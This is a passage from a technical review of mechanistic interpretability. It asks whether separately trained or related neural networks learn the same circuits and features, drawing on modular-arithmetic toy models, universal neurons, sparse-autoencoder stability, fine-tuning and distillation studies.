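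The main obstacle is computing time. Milo and colleagues could compare each biological network with 1,000 rewired versions because rewiring takes little computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion. For 1,000 random versions of the smaller model, training the transcoders alone would take about 210,000 hours. Twenty versions would take about 4,200 hours, which is more realistic, but the smallest p-value a study can reach with 20 controls is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

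## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out exactly

Several research groups have trained small networks only on arithmetic, and these probably give the cleanest test of whether separately trained networks arrive at the same circuits. Researchers can list every possible input with its correct answer and work out the algorithm from the weights. Training such small networks also takes little computing time, so researchers can repeat it dozens or hundreds of times with different random seeds.

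The standard task is addition modulo p, in which sums start again from 0 when they reach p. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

### Adding numbers as angles

A network can add modulo p by turning numbers into angles. Let the number a stand for the angle A = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Define B and C in the same way for the second input b and a possible answer c. The method has three steps:

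1. Represent each input by the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
3. Give every possible answer c the score
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when A + B − C is a whole number of turns. If p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, this happens only when c is the correct answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder, because adding p to the sum only adds k full turns to the angle.

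For p = 7 and k = 1, each unit is about 51.4 degrees. In the sum 3 + 6, the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for 6. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which belong to an angle of about 103 degrees, or two units. The answer is therefore 2, which is 9 − 7. The first row of the table shows the scores from step 3, and the other rows show the summed scores when a network uses more frequencies.

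| Frequencies | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38 over its neighbors. Frequency 2 gives its highest wrong scores to different answers, so adding it raises the lead to 1.60, and using all three frequencies raises it to 3.50. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1. Extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. For p = 113, the best wrong answer on any single frequency scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a very small error could change which answer scores highest.

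### Five networks, one formula

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized these pairs and learned to add the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

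Nanda and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence for the algorithm:

- The numbers that represent the inputs consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, of which later parts of the network use five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
- The weights from the MLP neurons to the output reduce to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neurons supply cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), as step 2 requires.
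- Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its error measure, the loss, by 70 percent.

The last result is especially convincing, because removing everything else would have done damage if the explanation had left out something important.

The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, before performance on new pairs jumped, so someone who tested only the network's answers would not have noticed it forming.

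The four other networks they trained with the same design used the same method, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) occur in two runs each, and none occurs in more. If each run's frequencies were drawn at random from the 56 distinct ones, we would expect about 2.8 such matches. The networks therefore use the same formula, but these five runs give no evidence that they share frequencies more often than chance predicts.

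No single frequency is better than the rest, so which frequencies a network uses depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero m, sums still come out right, because ma + mb = m(a + b). This leaves the task unchanged but turns each frequency into another, and when p is prime, a suitable m can turn any frequency into any other.

These five networks share a family of algorithms, meaning one formula with some values left open, but not an individual circuit. A catalog entry listing the main run's five frequencies would match at most one frequency in any other run.

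### The Clock and the Pizza

Even the formula can vary. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and reported two ways of carrying out step 2. They called the method above the Clock. In the other, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle, which requires no multiplication. The midpoint lies on the line through the center at angle (A + B)/2, at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the center. The network can then use absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, to produce approximately the score

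|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For 3 + 6 with p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.22, and the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08. For 1 + 1, the factor is 1, so the lead stays at 0.38. At frequency 2, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so a network with several frequencies can still answer correctly.

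Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. They then varied how much of the normal attention a network had. Networks with little attention mostly used the Pizza and those with more used the Clock, and the switch was fairly sharp. In wider networks it came at a higher level of attention. Both kinds of network reached 100 percent accuracy, so testing their answers wouldn't distinguish them.

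Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different circuits. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the total input each neuron receives before the ReLU. In both kinds of network, two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variation, and plotting the inputs in those dimensions gave the disc expected from the Pizza. This was also true of two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. Across hundreds of further networks, they found that the inputs to which neurons respond most strongly had nearly the same distribution in both designs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

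This is good evidence that the two designs represent their inputs in much the same way at that stage. But their outputs still differ. In the examples Zhong and colleagues measured, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between a and b in the Pizza network but much less in the Clock network. Whether to record one circuit or two depends on whether the catalog's users care about how the outputs differ, for instance because it shows which inputs are most likely to cause errors.

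Many of the networks fit neither description, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Only 34 percent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, so some of the other networks may have arranged the numbers in imperfect circles. But some used lines or three-dimensional curves instead, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks unexplained.

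### From addition to permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the method to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such that every combination can be undone. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

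Angles aren't enough for rearrangements, because the order in which they are done matters. Matrices can handle this. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm gives each possible answer c the score

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the case of modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(A + B − C), the formula from before multiplied by two. Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations from which all the others can be built, so researchers know in advance which ones a network could use.

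Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and reported that all the networks fit the algorithm. They also trained 50 networks on rearrangements of five objects, which have six basic representations besides a trivial one. Most networks used two, typically a one-dimensional representation called sign and a four-dimensional one called standard. Others used different or additional representations, and none used the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak but not strong universality, because the networks shared an algorithm but not the choice of representations.

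### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that the neurons sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all rearrangements that move the object in position 5 to position 1". They found almost no matrix multiplication.

One of their example neurons compares two positions, i and j. The first rearrangement moves the object in position 5 to position i, and the second moves the object in position j to position 1. Together they move an object from position 5 to position 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from the first rearrangement and 6 − 2j from the second, for a total of 2(i − j). If it fires, i is larger than j, and the network can rule out every answer that moves the object in position 5 to position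 1. If it doesn't fire, i is either equal to j or smaller, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect when i is smaller. Neurons like these for all 25 pairs of starting and ending positions are enough to identify the answer.

If this explanation is right, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve the network, because the neuron would then output 2|i − j|, which is zero only when i = j. With this change, the average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm, including the ablations, was equally consistent with cosets.

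Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the question by formal proof. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized version of a network, calculates how far the real network can depart from it, and derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. Testing all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements always gives a perfect guarantee, but a good explanation should give a similar one with less computation.

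Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. All of the networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described. Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation that combines the two papers' findings, in which a network's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves.

| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
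| Testing every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Combined explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent across the networks, but it was close to 100 percent for about half of them and zero for most of the rest. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues could identify how the network departed from their explanation, for instance by lacking some of the required neurons. They say they understand only about half of the networks.

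The zero for the coset explanation doesn't refute it, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a proof and made cautious assumptions where it left details open. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. So an intervention result that matches an explanation's prediction can be fairly weak evidence for it if other explanations predict the same result.

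The combined explanation also shows why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of these rearrangements much more often than the only other four-dimensional one. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other. The choice still varies between runs, but circuits that need fewer neurons seem to be more common, so a catalog could record which ones to expect.

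### One description for all the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*) argue that the algorithms reported for modular addition are versions of a single one, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

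A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can use approximate cosets instead. At frequency 14, the answers c ± 8 score almost as well as the right answer c, followed by c ± 16 and so on. At frequency 35, the next-best answers are c ± 42, then c ± 84 and so on. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of evenly spaced answers, and only c scores well at every frequency.

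This also helps to explain why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network adds up cosines at m randomly chosen frequencies, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other answer by more than δ times the maximum score. Here n is the modulus. With ρ and δ both at 0.5, the formula requires 12 frequencies for n = 113 and only 33 for n = 1,000,000. The trained networks of Nanda and colleagues managed with three to five. Experiments with many different moduli also showed the number of frequencies growing roughly with the logarithm of n.

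The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input representation, which learned all the available frequencies, about n/2. Adding either a layer or a trainable representation reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

They tested the idea across architectures, depths and training settings, and in most cases could replace neurons with the simple waves the theory assumes without losing accuracy. Based on Stander and colleagues' finding of exact cosets for rearrangements, they also suggest that networks trained on any group will learn coset-like circuits, but they hadn't tested the many groups between these two cases.

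The description unifies the field but leaves out some detail. It covers both the Clock and the Pizza, so we can't work out which pairs of inputs are difficult for a network just from knowing that it uses this algorithm. Wu and colleagues needed that kind of detail for their proofs.

### Results from 2026

Work in 2026 has mostly extended the family to new settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to do modular addition with pictures of the numbers. The model also learned waves and combined them using the trigonometric identities in step 2. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on reading numbers as tokens or on producing a score for each answer. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) mathematically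 analyzes what networks learn on finite groups in general.

The most useful result for a catalog concerns multiplication modulo a prime p. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on it use only a few frequencies, as in addition, when the waves are measured over the numbers' exponents instead of the numbers themselves. Every nonzero number modulo p is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Earlier researchers had not relabeled the numbers this way, and they found that the networks seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. Anyone searching these networks for the addition circuit without relabeling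 the numbers would have wrongly reported that it was absent.

### A catalog entry with free parameters

There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so it makes no sense to catalog each resulting circuit separately. A single entry could cover them all if it recorded what can vary:

| Field | Entry for addition modulo p |
|---|---|
| Parts | Waves in the input representation; neurons grouped by frequency; output weights that read cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) |
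| Function | Gives the highest score to the remainder of a + b |
| Free parameters | The modulus; the number and choice of frequencies; how strongly the scores depend on the difference between a and b |
| Recognition rule | Look for a few strong frequencies, if necessary after relabeling the numbers; check that the formula with those frequencies fits the output scores; remove those frequencies, then everything else |
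| Known exceptions | Networks that don't arrange the numbers in circles |

An auditor would use the entry to work out what to look for, then measure the free parameters in the new model. This takes more work than looking up a finished circuit but much less than starting from nothing.

Free parameters also make false matches easier. If the rule allowed all 56 frequencies, the formula would fit any scores that depend only on how far c is from the right answer, including those of a network that had memorized every sum. The match is informative because the networks use only a few frequencies and stop working without them. An entry should therefore state how many free parameters its rule has and which results would count as a mismatch.

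### Why language models may be different

A network has few good ways to do modular addition. Every answer is either right or wrong, the network has no other task, and training usually penalizes large weights, which favors compact solutions. Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the general method only with such a penalty or a similar constraint. But language models learn thousands of skills at once, and a rule that is right 80 percent of the time can still be worth learning. Many combinations of such rules could work about equally well, just as many gene circuits can perform the same function.

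Research on arithmetic in language models has produced less clear-cut results. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that pretrained models use waves to add numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics". According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. A small network trained only on months would probably learn to arrange them in a circle of twelve. A language model's method for one task seems to depend on what it has already learned for others.

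The small networks could also lead us to underestimate how many features language models share. Their frequencies vary from run to run because every frequency works equally well for the task, but few features of language are interchangeable. A feature for the end of a sentence, for example, is useful in almost any text. Networks trained on rearrangements, where some circuits need fewer resources than others, are more consistent in which circuits they use. Language models might therefore share the overall algorithm for a task less often than these small networks do, but share individual features more often.

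## Comparing models with the same architecture or a common ancestor

AI researchers can train the same language model several times on the same text, changing only the random seed, to see which circuits reappear, much as biologists might if they could rerun evolution. They can also compare related models, since developers often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Both comparisons can reveal matching circuits, but for different reasons.

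### Matching neurons between training runs

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 500 in one training run doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in another. Researchers therefore match neurons by what they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues ran five versions of GPT-2 medium, a language model with 98,304 MLP neurons, on the same 100 million tokens. They correlated the activations of each neuron in the first version with those of every neuron in the other four, and kept the highest correlation from each version.

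A high value could be an accident of the search, because the best of 98,304 candidates will often correlate fairly well with any given neuron. The models might also hold the same information but divide it among their neurons differently. In that case a random mixture of neurons would match about as well as a single neuron does. To allow for both possibilities, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which is roughly the same as rotating the layer's coordinates, and repeated the search. They defined the excess correlation of neuron i as the average, over the other four models, of

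(highest correlation of i with a real neuron) − (highest correlation of i with a rotated unit).

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.85 and its best rotated match has 0.30, the excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 1.3 percent, were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a good match in every run. The highest and lowest of its four correlations differed by about 0.1 on average.

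These percentages probably understate how much the models have in common. A neuron with a low score may respond to something that the other models represent as a direction spread over many neurons, which this method can't find.

### What the recurring neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal neurons into families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
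|---|---|---|
| Single word | One word or piece of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it (18 of the 26 letters have one) | Not given |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
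| Topic | Medical text, places in Japan and so on | Not given |

Most of these properties are simple and useful in almost any text, so it makes sense that every run learns them. The list may overrepresent simple properties, though, because Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons with automated tests, and topics are much harder to test for than letters or commas.

They also intervened on a few neurons chosen for their unusual weights, not for having matches in other runs. One neuron in the last layer barely favors any word over any other. When they fixed its activation at a high value, the model's next-word prediction became less certain, but the candidates stayed in almost the same order. The neuron does this by adding a large vector to the residual stream, which makes a later normalization step shrink everything else. A neuron with nearly opposite output weights made the prediction more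 certain. Another neuron partly switches off an attention head in the next layer by making it attend to the start of the text, where it picks up little information. When they removed this neuron's input to the head, the head attended less to the start and its output grew.

These experiments show that single neurons can have clear functions, but not that the same functions recur in every run. The evidence for recurrence comes from the weights. In all five runs, neurons that promote particular next words become common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that suppress particular words predominate at the very end.

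In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked universal neurons through training and ablated them. They compared five runs of GPT-2 small at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 to 5.6 and then 5.7 percent. Over 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90 percent were. Most of them already existed at the first checkpoint, so they formed in the first quarter of training, but the study doesn't show when in that quarter.

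Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially for those in the first layer, while doing the same to non-universal neurons changed them very little. The paper describes the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94 percent of the total. It seems unlikely that a model could lose that many neurons with so little effect, so the group may have been much smaller. Until its size is clear, we can't tell how much more a universal neuron matters than a non-universal one.

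### Sparse autoencoders that disagree about one model

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons, but their training also starts from a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the effect of that seed by repeatedly training autoencoders on one unchanged model, using the same data in the same order. Any differences in the learned features therefore had to come from the seed.

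Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

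By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other autoencoder was unrelated. Whether a catalog included this feature could therefore depend on which autoencoder it was built from.

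Larger autoencoders tend to have a smaller proportion of features that match between seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92 percent of features matched in autoencoders with 512 features, 87 percent with 4,096 and 54 percent with 32,768 (the largest could also use twice as many features at once). Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

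### Replies and more stable autoencoders

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic and that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement. Their measure is the average similarity of the paired features,

(1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair and n is the number of pairs. They reached 0.80 on language model activations with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This doesn't mean that 80 percent of the features matched. If 60 percent had perfect partners and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

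Song and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, TopK autoencoders must find the same features every time. In a test with 16 invented features, the TopK version recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU autoencoder. But on real models, Paulo and Belrose had found that ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones. I put more weight on the results from real models, because the test with invented features gave the autoencoder exactly as many features as there were to find, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

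A more detailed study suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it looks from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 percent. They matched features by decoder direction alone, a more lenient rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

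They also propose that the features are unstable because different runs may describe the same region with different features, much as two people can map the same field using different pairs of axes. In an artificial example with 100 known features, 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also lie in roughly the same region as those from another. But that region takes up the equivalent of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, far more than a plane, so finding it again is less surprising.

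Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of the features still scored well, as in the earlier experiments with untrained transformers, but few features were stable. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a problem that the description scores don't show.

Several methods improve agreement:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.
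- Others, according to their review, tie features to examples from the data, impose an order on the features, or train on text that the model itself wrote.
- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights. Among the features still in use, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

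The penalty works partly by removing features. At one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use, while the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a suitable number of features, and that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty might do about as well.

### Telling the model's differences from the tool's

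Whether a disagreement can come from the models, the tool or both depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Possible source of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Neurons in separately trained models | The models |
| Autoencoders retrained on one model | The tool |
| Repeated searches for a circuit in one model | The tool |
| Autoencoders trained on separate models | Both |

Circuit searches, like autoencoders, can give different results when repeated on the same model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports searching the language model Gemma-2-2B twice for the same circuit, with freshly drawn examples. Of all the connections found by either search, both found only 58 percent for one behavior and 77 percent for another. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), this overlap between repeated searches was 80 to 100 percent. A 55 percent overlap between two models' circuits would look like a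 real difference if repeated searches in one model overlapped by 95 percent, but not if they overlapped by 58 percent. A study that compares models should therefore report both overlaps.

Tools can also create false agreement. An earlier study matched features between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose point out that Google DeepMind had started all the autoencoders from the same random seed. The features may have lined up partly because the autoencoders began with the same weights.

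McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers it reconstructed activations less accurately than predicting their average would. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned one copy's activations with another's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder captured 85 to 99 percent of the variation. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

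This is compatible with the universal neurons in GPT-2. Each neuron's nonlinear function applies to that neuron alone, which makes the neuron a distinct unit. The residual stream has no such function, so a model can use almost any set of axes for it, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match.

The reconstruction result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a smaller model that McCann also studied, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise nearly as well when the noise had the same average and correlations as the real activations. A better test is whether individual features activate on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between feature activations rose from below 0.1 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The copies therefore seem to share a good deal, but a rotation doesn't make them identical. *Embryology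 of a Language Model* (2025) found a similar mixture at a coarser scale. Its maps of how attention heads relate to different kinds of token had much the same overall layout in four training runs, with unexplained differences in the details.

### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from the finished weights of a base model and continues training on other data. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a circuit survives fine-tuning. In the task, the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…"), and the model must say what one of them contains. In the base model, Llama-7B, the study found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The circuit works mainly with positions. Some heads find where the text mentions the box in question, others pass that position to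 the end of the prompt, and a final group retrieves the object from it.

They then tested exactly the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
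| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0 or 1 percent. The inherited circuit explains most, but not all, of each fine-tuned model's performance. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. The added heads performed the same functions as the originals.

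They also copied activations from one model into another. Llama-7B improved to match the arithmetic models when it received the outputs of their object-fetching heads. These activations didn't need to be rotated first, unlike those in McCann's separately trained models. Training can shift a model's coordinates. McCann found that an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia run differed by a rotation about half as large as the one between separate runs. But fine-tuning is usually much shorter than the original training, and in this case it left the coordinates close enough for the two models' parts to be interchangeable.

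Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well. They instead fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, and searched for the circuit at a series of checkpoints. Most of the nodes stayed the same, but the connections changed two to three times as fast as the nodes did. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can rewire a circuit as well as add parts to it.

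The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Prakash and colleagues tested whether the same heads still worked, not whether a new search would find the same connections. Some of the rewiring could also be noise, since the search kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of connections and a tiny change in score can move a connection near the cutoff in or out of the circuit. Wang and colleagues checked that their searches were more stable than in a model with random weights, but the overlap between repeated searches of one checkpoint would be a better comparison. For a catalog, the safest conclusion is that a list of heads is more likely to stay valid after fine-tuning than a list of connections, especially if the model has learned a new skill.

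### Circuits that survive distillation

Distillation is a harsher test. It trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 are well known.

In one task, a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a number above 32. The teacher was right 94 percent of the time and the student 87 percent. A head in the student's layer 4 attends to the text in almost the same way as the teacher's comparison head in layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945.

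In the other task, the model reads "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". The teacher was right 95 percent of the time and the student 35 percent, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The teacher has "name movers", heads that copy the correct name to the output, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head in the student that did this.

The comparison head described as "remapped" into the smaller model may instead have been inherited from the larger one, its teacher. The smaller model, the student, began training with a copy of every other layer of the teacher, and the two heads have the same number within their layers. If the teacher's layer 9 became the student's layer 4, the student had this head from the start.

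Two of the teacher's name movers are also in layer 9, so the student probably started with copies of them as well. These copies may have become useless because the copying left out layers they depended on. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's smaller number of layers. This is still a guess, based on one circuit that survived and one that was lost.

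*Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for continuing a sequence of numbers. Both the teacher and the student had heads that carry numbers to the end of the prompt, but one of the teacher's heads had a behavior that its counterpart in the student lacked. Developers may be able to influence which mechanisms survive distillation. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains the student to match the teacher's answers and also its activations in chosen parts of the circuit. This brought the performance of the student's circuit close to that of the teacher's. As a control, the study also paired teacher heads with student heads at random.

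### Homology as a ground for matching

Biologists call two genes homologous if they descend from the same ancestral gene. Resemblance alone doesn't establish homology, because it can also come from convergent evolution. The attention heads in Llama-7B and Vicuna-7B are homologous in this sense, whereas the matching neurons in separately trained copies of GPT-2 resemble each other because similar training produced them independently.

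A common ancestor is a stronger basis for matching circuits than a shared architecture, partly because researchers don't have to search for each component's counterpart. If a circuit in Llama-7B uses head 3 of layer 21, they know before looking at any activations that the counterpart in Vicuna-7B is also head 3 of layer 21. They can test that one head instead of picking the best match from all the heads in the model, so a good match is much less likely to be a coincidence. In a separately trained model, head 3 of layer 21 could have an unrelated function.

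Models with a common ancestor also share details that the task doesn't require. Many sets of coordinates would work equally well in the residual stream, so two models that use nearly the same set almost certainly inherited it. This is why an auditor can test a known circuit directly on a fine-tuned model, and it probably also explains why merging models by averaging their weights usually works only if they come from the same base. Similar activations alone don't guarantee that two models share coordinates or connections.

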